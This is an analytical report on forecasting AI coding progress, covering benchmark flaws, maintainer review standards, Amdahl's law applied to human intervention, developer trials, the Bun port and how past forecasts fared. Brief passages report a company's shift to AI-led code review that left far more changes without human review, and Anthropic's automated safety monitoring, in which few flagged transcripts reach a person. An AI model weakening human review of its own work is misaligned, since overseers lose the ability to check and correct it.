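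Programmers write tests for problems they have thought of, so tests are also not a random sample. At Cursor, agents wrote code that gradually used up memory or stopped because two processes were waiting for each other. A person using the browser would have noticed these faults, but the agents often did not. They also neglected speed until Cursor imposed time limits.

Some properties of a program don't show up when it runs. For example, a design can produce the right answers today but make next year's changes very difficult. Users also can't tell from a high score how serious the remaining faults are, which is one reason the gap between passing 95% and 100% of tests in ProgramBench matters.

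### What maintainers would merge

Maintainers of open-source projects review each proposed change, or patch, and decide whether to merge it into the official version. Asking them is one way to measure some of what automatic tests miss, and METR has compared their standards with such tests.

In 2025 METR gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet 18 tasks from large open-source projects. The agent passed the tests on 38% of them, but METR judged none of its patches ready to merge. The patches often lacked documentation or proper tests of their own, or had code quality problems. Those that passed the tests needed a little under half an hour of further work on average, so the agent's work was still useful.

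In March 2026 METR published a larger comparison, in which four maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written patches for three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They would have rejected about half of the patches that passed the tests. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already merged, and METR's figure of about half adjusts for this inconsistency. METR also notes that the agents, unlike human contributors, could not revise their patches in response to comments.

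The patches came from models released up to late 2025. The best evidence on newer models comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin. Open-source maintainers wrote 150 tasks and decided which faults would stop them from merging a patch (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). A patch with any such fault scores zero, and the rest get partial or full credit depending on their quality.

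Claude Opus 4.8 scored best, with 51.8% on all 150 tasks, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. These sets are nested, so the averages imply about 87% on the easiest 50 tasks and 55% on the middle 50. A forecaster could therefore judge the same model's work nearly ready to merge or almost worthless, depending on which tasks they consider typical.

Some of the failures are also matters of opinion. In one task, Opus 4.8 had to send every warning through a new function. For multi-line warnings, it used the function only for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the same place. Users would see the same text, but the maintainer treated this as a reason to reject the patch, because multi-line warnings would break if someone later changed where the function sends its output. That concern is real, but many companies would accept the patch. Maintainer approval is therefore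 a stricter standard than working code, and forecasters need to specify which standard they mean.

### When the requirements keep changing

Most software changes for years after its first release, while the benchmarks above mostly score a program or patch once. Snorkel AI's *SlopCode Bench*, a leaderboard for the SlopCodeBench benchmark, reports how well agents extend their own code. The benchmark has 36 problems, divided into 196 checkpoints. In one problem, the agent first builds a tool that searches Python code for text, then extends it to search by code structure, and later to make corrections automatically. The agent never sees the tests or later requirements in advance.

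The leaderboard gives three scores, each the share of checkpoints that meet a condition:

- The core score requires the program to pass the core tests for the current checkpoint.
- The isolated score requires it to pass all the tests for the current checkpoint.
- The strict score requires it to solve the current checkpoint and every earlier one.

| Model | Core | Isolated | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
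| GPT-6 Astra | 69.4% | 31.6% | 16.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.9% | 32.1% | 14.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 74.0% | 29.6% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 66.8% | 28.1% | 14.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.7% | 17.4% | 9.2% |

GPT-6 Astra has the highest strict score in the November 2026 version. Its percentages correspond to 136, 62 and 32 checkpoints. Under the strict rule, an agent earns no more credit on a problem after its first failure. With 32 checkpoints over 36 problems, GPT-6 Astra completed fewer than one per problem, on average, before failing.

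Most of the drop from 69% to 16% comes from incomplete work at each stage, such as unhandled edge cases, rather than accumulating requirements. Astra loses 74 checkpoints between the core and isolated scores, when it must also pass the remaining tests for the same stage. It loses another 30 when earlier stages count too. The missing work at each stage is much like the work in Brooks's first factor.

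Some loss under the strict rule is also arithmetically unavoidable. If Astra had a 31.6% chance of passing each checkpoint, independently of the others, its strict score would be about 8.5%. It scored almost twice that, so its successes cluster, either in certain problems or in the early stages. The strict rule is also harsher than most customers would be. A customer who found a bug after the first release would report it, and the agent could fix it before adding more features.

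Progress has been slow on this measure. GPT-6 Astra completed only three more checkpoints than GPT-5.5 under the strict rule. By contrast, the success rate on E2E-SWE, where agents build from a fixed specification, tripled between Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 5.

Snorkel AI also measures code quality by erosion, the share of a program's complexity that lies in functions with a branching score above 10. Each function is weighted by its branching score times the square root of its length. Astra's erosion was 0.56, so more than half of its programs' complexity was in functions that are hard to follow. Lower erosion did not reliably go with more working checkpoints. One GPT-5.4 run had an erosion of 0.28 but a strict score of only 9.2%. The leaderboard includes no human programmers, so there is no human baseline for judging whether either erosion figure is unusual.

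### When tests reject correct code

Faulty tests can also make models look worse than they are. OpenAI audited 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks and found serious faults in at least 59.4% of them (82 tasks). In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required a particular way of writing the code, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the task description never mentioned. Another 5.1% had other faults.

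The 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If their tests rejected every correct solution written from the description alone, a perfect programmer would score about 84%. A forecaster who saw scores level off near there might conclude that the models had stopped improving, when the tests were limiting the scores. The 59.4% figure can't be extended to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI deliberately examined the tasks where faults were most likely.

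OpenAI also found that the training data of leading models included some of the problems, which raises their scores. A model can pass a test that requires an unstated function name if it has memorized the original solution. The same benchmark can therefore underrate a model's skill and overrate its usefulness. These errors won't necessarily cancel out, and their balance may change between generations of models.

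### More code and fewer extra releases

If agents were turning compute into useful software at a fixed rate, the effect should be visible across the economy. In research that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang looked for that effect. They found that AI had raised coding activity by as much as 180% but releases by only 30%, and that downloads had not risen to match.

With 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases, activity is 2.8 times its earlier level and releases are 1.3 times theirs, so each release would involve more than twice as much coding activity as before. The 180% is the top of a range, so the typical gap is smaller, but a forecaster who assumed that releases grow in proportion to coding activity could have overestimated the increase in releases by as much as sixfold.

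Poor code could explain the gap, since programs with more errors need more work before release. But there are other possible explanations, including some that would reflect well on AI.

The simplest explanation is delay. Large programs take time to finish and new ones take time to find users, so downloads could rise later. Activity may also be a misleading measure if programmers who work with agents save their changes in smaller pieces or try and abandon more ideas. Releases may have become larger instead of more frequent. Or coding may have sped up while review and approval did not, in which case better code alone would change little.

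Downloads depend on demand as well as quality. People have limited time for new programs, and a good new application may take users from an old one. Much of the extra code may also be in software that nobody downloads, such as a company's internal tools or programs people write for their own use. Agents can also reduce downloads by writing a small function where a programmer would have downloaded a library. The one-agent browser, for example, used no outside Rust libraries, so it added nothing to the download counts of the libraries that FastRender relied on.

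These explanations predict different things. If delay is the main cause, the gap should narrow over the next year or two even if the models don't change. If quality is the main cause, releases with more AI-written code should bring more bug reports and more withdrawn changes. If most of the new software is private, its benefits should appear in companies' costs and output rather than in public downloads.

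## The human work that the forecast leaves out

One possible reason why releases have grown much less than coding activity is that agents sped up the coding and left people to do the rest. The time people spend on the rest is the human intervention cost, and it has four parts:

- Specifying means deciding what the software should do and telling the agent. Whole-program benchmarks supply this part for free.
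- Checking means finding out whether the agent did it.
- Correcting means repairing what is wrong, or explaining to the agent how to repair it.
- Dividing up means splitting the job into pieces that agents can finish and fitting the results together.

Tests can do some of the checking, but not all of it. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, cite a case in which a physicist supervising a coding agent found an invalid physical calculation in a program that had passed its numerical tests. Only someone who knew the physics could have noticed the error. An organisation that builds its own software also has to pay to switch to it, maintain it and deal with its failures. Better agents may make the code cheaper to write, but Malo and colleagues treat it as an open question whether those other costs would also fall.

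A throughput forecast leaves out all four parts of the human work. Time-horizon forecasts also leave out most of them, because METR's staff specify the tasks and write the scoring before any agent starts.

### The limit that human work sets

Suppose a project takes one unit of time without AI. People still have to do a share h of that work, and agents do the rest s times faster. The new total is h + (1 − h)/s, so

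speed-up = 1/(h + (1 − h)/s)

As agents get faster, the time their work takes shrinks towards zero and the speed-up approaches 1/h, where h is the share of the original work that people still do. If that share is 20%, the project can go at most 5 times faster, however much compute the agents have. This is Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in 1967 for programs that run on many processors at once.

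| Share people still do | Agents 10 times faster | Agents 100 times faster | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 5% | 6.9 | 16.8 | 20 |

When the human share is 20% and agents are already ten times faster, making them another ten times faster raises the overall speed-up by only about a third. Cutting the human share to 5% instead would nearly double it. A forecaster therefore needs a trend for the human share at least as much as a trend for compute.

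The limit can be lower than 1/h, because agents create human work that the original project didn't have. Somebody has to read the code an agent writes, which a programmer who had written it would already understand. If reading takes another 10% of the original time, the limit falls from 5 to 3.3. The limit can also rise, since better models may take over work that people do today.

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human code review became the constraint as Claude wrote more of Anthropic's code, and the company called this a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

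### Whether human work grows with the project

Amdahl's law takes the human share as given. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, proposes a model of where it comes from and how it changes with the size of the job:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

- H is the total human effort.
- E is the size of the task, counted as the number of decisions it contains.
- ν (the Greek letter nu) is the share of decisions that are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. Specifying each of these costs one unit of effort.
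- c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs per decision of checking (verifying), correcting and dividing up (decomposing).

Liang claims that better agents lower the coefficient (the sum in brackets) but leave the exponent of E at 1, so doubling the task still doubles the human effort. In one simulated case, 30% of decisions are novel and people spend 0.84 units of effort per decision. With a much more capable agent, they spend 0.36. Most of the reduction comes from correction, which falls from 0.49 to 0.04. Specification stays at 0.30 because Liang gave both agents the same share of novel decisions.

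Liang assumes this linearity from the start. If every decision has a fixed average cost, the total must be proportional to the number of decisions, a step Liang describes as essentially bookkeeping. The simulations can't test the assumption because they handle decisions one at a time and add up the costs, which would produce a straight line for any agent. The fitted exponents, from 0.999 to 1.004, show that the program works as intended, and Liang says the simulations don't prove the model.

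The model's boldest prediction is that human effort either grows in proportion to the task or, once an agent can handle everything, stops growing, with nothing in between. Liang thinks this prediction is the most likely to be wrong, and three of the assumptions behind it look weak.

Checking may not need people where tests or a proof checker can judge the result, so c_v and c_c could fall close to zero there. Liang accepts this but points out that ν remains, because a failed test shows that an answer is wrong, not what the person wanted.

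Agents might also learn during a task. Suppose the chance that the agent has to ask about a decision falls as 1/t, where t counts the decisions so far. The expected number of questions in a project of E decisions is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/E, which grows only with the logarithm of E. A project of 1,000 decisions would need 7 or 8 questions, and a project of a million would need about 14. If a constant 10% of decisions were novel, the same projects would need 100 and 100,000 questions. Liang considers such learning the most likely reason the model would eventually fail, but says no current system learns this way, because agents add to their notes during a task without changing their parameters.

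Specifications also come in layers, so one instruction can determine thousands of later choices. Liang acknowledges this but asserts, without a derivation, that specification would still grow almost as fast as the task. Even a slightly smaller exponent matters for large software. If specification grew as E^0.8, a project 100 times larger would need only about 40 times as much specification.

Liang could be too optimistic about other projects, because people often don't know what they want until they see it. Liang's example is an instruction to turn $10,000 into an app that earns $100,000 a year. The owner may have preferences that this instruction leaves out, such as not wanting an app that is barely legal or one that collapses after six months. Each proposal from the agent can reveal another such preference, and a longer project gives more chances for this to happen.

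### Fewer interventions that each take longer

Agents can also improve without saving people much time. Thomas Kwa warned in the list of limitations he wrote for METR that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if an AI system needs half as many human interventions, he expects each one to take more labour because the system will fail in more complex ways.

Suppose a job used to need ten human interventions of 10 minutes each, or 100 minutes. A better agent needs only five, but each takes 18 minutes. The total is now 90 minutes, so halving the number of interventions saves only 10% of the human time, and it would save nothing if each one took 20 minutes.

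The factor of 1.8 is only an illustration, and Kwa offers a judgement rather than a measurement. The judgement is plausible because a person called in after an agent has worked for eight hours has more to read than one called in after an hour. But interventions could instead get shorter if agents learned to explain clearly where they were stuck.

Kwa says that to convert time horizons into a speed-up, researchers would need to know how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking and writing code by hand, for tasks of various lengths and models with various horizons. Benchmark scores don't include this data, but he suggests getting it from the logs of coding tools or from screen recordings.

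### METR's trials with real developers

A randomized trial can measure the combined effect of all this on human time. METR ran one from February to June 2025. Liang reports that 16 experienced developers completed 246 tasks on their own projects, which they had worked on for an average of five years. METR randomly decided for each task whether the developer could use AI. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), although the developers believed AI had made them 20% faster.

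Liang argues that developers slowed down because the tasks were novel to the AI models, so specifying and checking the work took more time than the agents saved. That may be right, but nobody measured the tasks' novelty, ν, separately. If the developers had been faster, Liang's model could have explained that too, with a low ν.

The result is now mainly of historical interest because the tools have changed so much. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant found it believable that AI had slowed them down during the trial, but much harder to believe a few months later. They had also kept some important or daunting tasks out of the trial so they wouldn't risk having to do them without AI.

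This kind of selection badly weakened METR's follow-up trial (METR, 2026). The trial began in August 2025, and its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, submitted more than 800 tasks. With AI, returning developers took 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new recruits took 4% less (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out zero effect.

METR considers these figures unreliable and thinks the true speed-up was probably larger. More developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that were assigned to "no AI". Others ran several agents at once and did unrelated work while they waited, so they could not easily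 say how long a task had taken.

This bias can be strong. If AI halves the time on 40 of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, the true saving is 20%. If developers withhold 30 of the 40 tasks where AI helps, the trial includes only ten such tasks among 70 and measures a saving of 7%.

Trials like these will probably get harder to run as models improve, because they depend on people agreeing to work without AI. Forecasters are therefore losing one of the few direct measures of human time as it becomes more important.

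### A company that doubled its output

Company records avoid the problem of refusal but lack random assignment. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer within a year. The company measured output in merged pull requests. A pull request is a proposed change that colleagues can review before it joins the main code.

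The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The average pull request did not get smaller, and feature and bug-fix pull requests increased faster than routine ones, so developers had not simply split their work into more pieces.

Some of that growth might have happened without AI. To estimate how much, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they adopted AI, then subtracted the change among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their preferred estimate is a gain of 1.46 times. Two stricter methods, which compare each developer only with people who had not yet adopted AI, gave gains of about 14% and 18%, and neither was clearly different from zero. He and colleagues argue that those methods understate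 an effect that builds up with use. Because developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

Adopting AI also raised output more in newer repositories, by 44% in those created since 2022 compared with 12% in older ones. The 12% gain could be due to chance. Most large systems are old, so extrapolating from new projects could overstate the gain for them.

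Spending on tokens grew far faster than output. From July 2025 to April 2026, the company's monthly spending on Claude Code rose about 20-fold, from $42 to $856 per developer, while pull requests per developer rose about 1.7-fold. Part of the spending increase probably came from developers switching from Cursor, whose costs the comparison omits. Even so, a forecast that output would rise in proportion to token spending would have been far too high.

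Human review could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which grew 3.1-fold in total while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold, doubling the load on each reviewer. The company responded mainly by letting AI do more of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI tool | about 19% | about 84% |
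| Received a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |

Together with the growth in volume, these shares imply that about nine times as many pull requests received no human review. AI-written pull requests also took about 20% longer to get from first human review to merge than comparable human-written ones.

The company partly escaped the limit described by Amdahl's law by giving up some of the human work. Whether that really saved work depends on what the reviews had been catching. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, and AI-written changes did not lead to unusually many bug fixes in the following two weeks. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they can't rule out slower damage, such as code that nobody at the company understands.

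Open-source projects show a similar but less clear pattern. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that, across 224 organisations, people reviewed AI-assisted pull requests less often than other pull requests, with a median gap of about 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, which suggests that a few very active contributors caused it. In another sample, *On Autopilot?* (2026) finds that most pull requests made by people working with AI closed without explicit review.

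### The port of Bun

The strongest evidence against a persistent human share of the work is the rewrite of Bun, a widely used program for running JavaScript outside a browser. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, had Claude translate it from the programming language Zig into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, and that the port took 11 days. Sumner estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, so this is a company's account of its own product. But the port is in use. Willison (2026) found the names of 563 Rust source files inside the released version of Claude Code, which runs on Bun.

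Suppose the small team had been three people working 2,000 hours each, and Sumner spent 12 hours a day on the port. His roughly 130 hours would then have replaced 6,000, about 45 times as many. The human share of the port would be roughly 2%, far below the 20% that would limit the speed-up to 5 times.

Sumner's preparation shows why the share could be so low.

1. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate the patterns in the Zig code, and Claude wrote the results down as a porting guide.
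2. Agents worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory, which Rust requires the programmer to state. Other agents reviewed their answers, and Sumner read through them himself.
3. He tried the process on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest.
4. When the full run began, agents working in the same folder undid one another's changes within minutes. Sumner had Claude rewrite the process to forbid the commands responsible.
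5. Up to 64 agents then translated the files, and two other agents reviewed every change.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, the translation took about two days, and none of the resulting code compiled. Agents fixed about 1,600 compiler errors in roughly 12 hours. Most of the remaining time was spent on cleanup and on getting the program's functions and tests to work. Sumner monitored the agents on most of the project's 11 days, reading their output for problems. When he found one, he changed the process that produced the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

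All four parts of the human intervention were unusually small here. The Zig program already specified almost every decision. Its test suite, with about a million assertions, was written in TypeScript, so it also worked on the new version. The Rust compiler rejects many of the memory errors that had prompted the rewrite. The original's files provided a ready-made way to divide the work.

People had already done most of that work. Sumner started writing Bun in 2021 and took a year to build the initial version. He and his team then spent years adding features and tests. A forecaster who counts only the 11 days measures how fast agents can translate a finished design.

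The port is also good evidence against Liang's strict linearity. Three hours of discussion set the rules for over half a million lines, and a program twice as long would probably not have needed six. Monitoring may be different, since a person has to read twice as much when the output doubles. If all of Sumner's time grew in proportion to the code, a port of the 40-million-line Linux kernel would take about 9,900 human hours, or five working years. The imaginary fleet in the first forecast produced that many lines in under five minutes. Doubling the fleet would save a little over two minutes of computing time without reducing the human hours.

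### Research work at OpenAI and Anthropic

Bun had an original to copy, but research does not. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the six months to July 2026, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An AI classifier judged the sessions, and the analysis excluded those with uncertain outcomes.

The figure also means that a substantial minority of these tasks succeeded with no intervention, which is impressive for work that takes half a day or more. But it covers only the share of tasks with interventions, not how long the interventions took, so Kwa's question remains open. It also excludes failed tasks, which may have taken people's time as well.

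By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. But people still set the priorities and judged the results, and very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, so the ratio does not imply a fourfold increase in research. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts.

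Anthropic reports a faster change. Raj's *AI is now building AI* describes the company's index of how much of its AI research and development Claude performs, on a scale from Epoch AI. The scale runs from level 0, where AI has no part in the work, to level 5, where it works with no human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", completing most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. By August 2026, 26% of the work had reached level 4, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% had reached at least level 3, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction, but none had reached level 5.

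These are Anthropic's own ratings. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company drew on internal messages and other work records. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges there is no standard method and that using AI to evaluate AI-generated work carries risks.

Even if AI does lead 26% of the work, cutting people's time on that part to zero would make the whole only 1/0.74 = 1.35 times faster if nothing else changed. But the other work has changed too. Suppose people spend a tenth of their former time on the work that AI leads, half on the 64% where it collaborates, and all of it on the remaining 10%. Human time would then fall to about 45% of its old level, a speed-up of 2.2 times.

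The 26% depended partly on better models and partly on an organisation that could direct them. At level 4 a person has already found the problem and decided that it is worth solving. Anthropic also has research code, experiments and staff who can recognise a good result, all of which an agent starting from an empty folder would lack.

Some human checking has already stopped growing with output. Anthropic ran about 30,000 agents at any one time in August, and its safety monitoring flagged roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. Mint reports that about 50 of those reached a person. This contradicts Liang's assumption that people must inspect a fixed share of what agents produce, though the monitoring looks for dangerous behaviour and would not catch ordinary bugs.

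A forecaster who treated Anthropic's human share as fixed in February would have been too pessimistic by August. But two readings from a prototype index are a poor basis for a trend. If the share of work that AI leads kept rising by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach 100% in early 2028. It could level off well before that, since people probably handed over the easiest tasks first. Even at 100%, people would still choose the tasks and supervise, because the definition of level 4 includes both.

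## How earlier forecasts turned out

Many forecasts about AI and software have now reached, or nearly reached, their target dates. Some proved too cautious within weeks of publication, while others predicted changes that did not happen by the date given.

### Time horizons that outran the forecast

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra forecast the longest 50% time horizon METR would report by the end of the year. Her median was 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. The longest at the time was 4 hours 49 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours by December, and she added a few hours in case the faster recent trend was real.

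Reaching a 24-hour horizon required 2.3 doublings. The next month, Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of about 12 hours, which accounted for 1.3 of them. By early March, Cotra (2026) had called her software forecasts "much too conservative" in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* and guessed that agents' horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of the year.

The measurement alone was weak grounds for such a large revision, because its interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours and the low end was barely above Opus 4.5's horizon. On Planned Obsolescence, she also cites Opus 4.6's results on METR's 19 longest software tasks, of which it solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. She adds that agents had written a compiler and a browser that would have taken people weeks or months. But she kept her probability that AI would fully automate AI research in 2026 at about 10%, because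 research also requires judgement and creativity.

Her original forecast could still turn out too high under its own rule, because she forecast a reported number. The longest horizon in METR's main series by October was 17.4 hours. Malo and colleagues note that METR no longer actively updates that series, and with so few long tasks in the suite, models may have passed 24 hours long ago without METR being able to report it.

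Malo and colleagues also ran a backtest, fitting a trend only to leading models released before February 2025 and checking its predictions against later ones. All eight later models had longer horizons than the trend predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. That is almost two doublings, so on a trend that doubled every 207 days, the typical model arrived about a year early.

All eight models were above the line, but this is weaker evidence than eight independent tests would be, because one lasting improvement in training methods could have put them all there. Malo and colleagues add that the choice of models and changes in the mix of tasks may have affected the result. Still, anyone who extended the old trend in February 2025 would have predicted dates that were too late.

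Other forecasts may have been too high. In mid-2025 the blogger jamesoofou (2025) predicted that by mid-2026 AI would do programming tasks that take skilled people 64 hours. METR's figure of 17.4 hours is 1.9 doublings below that, about as far below the forecast as the eight models were above theirs. Here too, METR's tasks are too short to show whether the forecast was wrong.

### A browser three years early

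In January, Willison (2026) predicted that by 2029 somebody would have built "a full web browser mostly using AI assistance". He thought existing test suites would make the job much easier. Later that month, Cursor announced FastRender, a browser its agents had written, and Willison said he might have been off by three years. After a programmer directing a single agent built a smaller browser in three days, Willison raised his forecast and said he expected a small team using AI to build a "production-grade" browser by 2029.

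FastRender did not meet the forecast's original wording, because a full browser runs JavaScript and FastRender had it switched off. Willison counted it anyway because its quality was roughly what he had in mind. He also wrote that he didn't expect such projects to compete with Chrome or Firefox any time soon. His forecast was far too cautious about a demonstration, but it is still unresolved for a browser people would rely on.

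### What 421 people expected of 2025

A survey that asks everyone the same questions is better evidence than single predictions, which are easy to cherry-pick. Epoch AI reports how well 421 respondents to an AI Digest survey forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025.

| Measure | Value given in the survey | Median forecast | Outcome | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | About right |
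| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | About right |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software issues) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | Too high |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | Too low |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% | Too low |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | Too low |
| Americans naming technology as the top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | About 0.6% | Too high |

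The respondents were mostly early in their careers and optimistic about the pace of AI. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected such machines by 2030 made forecasts about as accurate as those who expected them later.

Part of the revenue error came from the survey, which gave a figure from August 2024. By that December, the companies' annualized revenue (one month's revenue times twelve) was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents assumed revenue would double or triple each year. Even tripling the December figure gives $19.2 billion, which is far too low because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

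Cotra came third in the survey, but her forecasts were too high for nearly every benchmark and too low for revenue, which she put at $17 billion. She points out that this is the opposite of the usual belief that people underestimate benchmark progress and overestimate how useful AI will be. Revenue is an imperfect measure of usefulness, though, because customers pay for an agent's failed attempts as well as its finished programs.

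By contrast, the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, concludes in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. That conclusion doesn't cover the experts' economic forecasts. They expect the share of work hours assisted by AI to rise from 2% to 18% by 2030, according to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, but nobody can check that forecast yet.

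### How fast AI 2027 is coming true

The scenario *AI 2027* included many numbers for 2025, and its authors have since checked them. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimates that measurable progress ran at about 65% of the scenario's pace. The authors later raised this to about 75%. The original estimate combines very different results:

- SWE-bench Verified was supposed to go from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The best model reached 74.5%, so it covered 2.5 of the 13 points.
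- OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October instead of June.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central curve from the authors' model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.
- The speed-up of AI research from using AI was well behind. The AI Futures Project explains that its estimate for early 2025 had been too high, because METR had not yet published the trial in which AI slowed developers down.

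Compute growth was mostly on schedule, with the possible exception of the largest training run. Averaging all 15 predictions directly gives a higher pace of 75%, because 7 of them concerned compute. The authors prefer to average within categories first, because they are much less certain about what a given amount of compute will achieve than about how much compute there will be. Most of the risk in a forecast that starts from compute lies in predicting what that compute will achieve.

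The scenario came out in April 2025, and in it AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those 21 to 33 months become 32 to 51, which gives dates from late 2027 to mid-2029. At 75%, the dates are August 2027 to the end of 2028. The authors expect growth in compute and staff to slow, and allowing for this moved their original range to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

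Progress can fall behind the AI 2027 scenario without falling behind its authors' forecasts. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says the scenario's timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. But Lifland and Jurkovic published later medians, 2030 and 2028 respectively, for an AI that could outdo the best programmers, and three professional forecasters gave a combined median of 2033.

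In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. The project defines that point as when an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. New evidence caused this shift of more than a year, so the next few measurements could move the date just as far in either direction.

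### Ninety percent of the code

The best-known forecast about programming with a deadline came from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, in March 2025. Taylor quotes him as saying, "In 3 to 6 months… AI is writing 90 percent of the code." According to Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, he added that AI might be writing essentially all of it within 12 months. In the Council on Foreign Relations transcript of the event, he also concedes that he could be wrong about how much AI would change.

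The six-month deadline passed in September 2025. Taylor scored the claim as false in the relevant sense, and objected to counting lines at all. The Information asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, about the prediction, and Claude gave it an F. Claude estimated that AI generated about 40% of all code and 20% to 25% of the code that reached production. A chatbot's summary of surveys is poor evidence, but it seems unlikely that the true share of all code was 90% when the estimate was 40%.

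*Anthropic CEO says 90% of code written by teams at the company* quotes Amodei defending a narrower version of the prediction, which he said was "absolutely true now" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with. Redwood Research doubted that it was true even at Anthropic. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, put the AI-written share at "pretty much 100%" across the company. Anthropic later gave a figure of 80%, according to The Next Web. The two figures probably counted different things, which is a reason to distrust any such percentage given without a definition.

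Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026) revisited Amodei's prediction exactly a year later. It concluded that he had not been exactly right, but AI might well be writing 90% or more of new lines by then. Much of that code was in programs that nobody would otherwise have written. Suppose people keep writing 100 million lines a year and agents add 900 million lines of new programs. AI would then write 90% of new code without replacing any of the code people write.

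### Claims about jobs

The share of code that AI writes is therefore weak evidence about programmers' jobs, and Amodei himself said that a company where Claude writes 90% of the code usually needs just as many engineers. Others made stronger claims. Taylor lists a false prediction that Manus, an AI agent, would be good enough in six more months to "replace 50% of all white collar jobs". The programmer Victor Taelin also wrongly predicted that his company would have a system that "codes like Taelin" by the end of 2025, and he offered to bet up to $100,000 on it. He defined coding like him as proving theorems in a proof assistant as competently as he could.

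Employment data don't suggest that AI has replaced programmers so far. Malo and colleagues report that US software publishers employed 652,900 people in August 2026, 1.7% below the peak of November 2022. Job postings for software developers have fallen by two-thirds since February 2022, but almost 60% of that fall came before ChatGPT's release. Postings have risen 16% since January 2025. These are rough measures, because publishers also employ people who don't program and many programmers work in other industries.

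### What the errors have in common

These cases support only part of the popular summary that AI keeps beating expectations on benchmarks while finished products, jobs and the wider economy lag behind.

| Subject | Forecast too low | About right | Forecast too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Old trend in the backtest; Cotra's 24 hours, in her own view | *AI 2027*'s model | *AI 2027*'s published curve |
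| Other benchmarks | Cybench, OSWorld | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified; most of Cotra's for 2025 |
| Products | Willison's browser, as a demonstration | | |
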